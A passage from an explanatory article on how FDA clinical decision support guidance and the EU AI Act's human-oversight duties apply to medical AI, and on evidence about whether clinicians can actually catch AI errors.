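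For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, the sources and the evidence that the software works. They should also show how the patient's details match the guideline and point out missing data. For the 14-hour scan, the software would display the time of the scan next to the six-hour rule, the comparison the brother needed.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also warns that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A tool that advised an emergency department on whether to send the headache patient home would probably count as a device, even if it read only the radiologist's report and not the scan. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes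 that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

The agency also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single diagnosis, provided the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other conditions. This makes review harder when the software is wrong, because the professional doesn't see the alternatives. In the headache case, the dispute is over whether a bleed is improbable enough to leave out.

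None of these exemptions applies to software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, although its existing policy is not to enforce the device rules for some functions it considers low risk. The exemption therefore depends on review by a professional, and the guidance has no similar test for lay people. Covington lists consumer tools among the subjects that the 2026 guidance barely covers.

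### The European requirement

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the maker of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Most medical devices that contain AI are high-risk, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

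These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. They will apply to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The rules for devices could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the delay became law, describes a European Commission proposal to make medical device law the main framework.

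The Act's duties on users also don't cover personal, non-professional use, so nobody has to assign a competent overseer when a patient at home asks a chatbot about her headache.

### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Both sets of rules assume that a competent professional with the right information can catch an AI's mistakes. The evidence for this is strongest when the professional can compare a statement with its source, as the g-AMIE reviewers did. The reviewers were much less successful at improving the diagnosis, which required weighing the same findings differently.

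Training and access to sources may not be enough. Flawed recommendations still seem to have misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, even though they had been trained in AI. The FDA wants software to provide information like citations, but citations didn't protect the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study.

The American test also concerns whether the software is intended to let a professional review the basis of its advice, so a product can pass even if no professional actually does so. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test with users whether such review is possible. Neither its guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.
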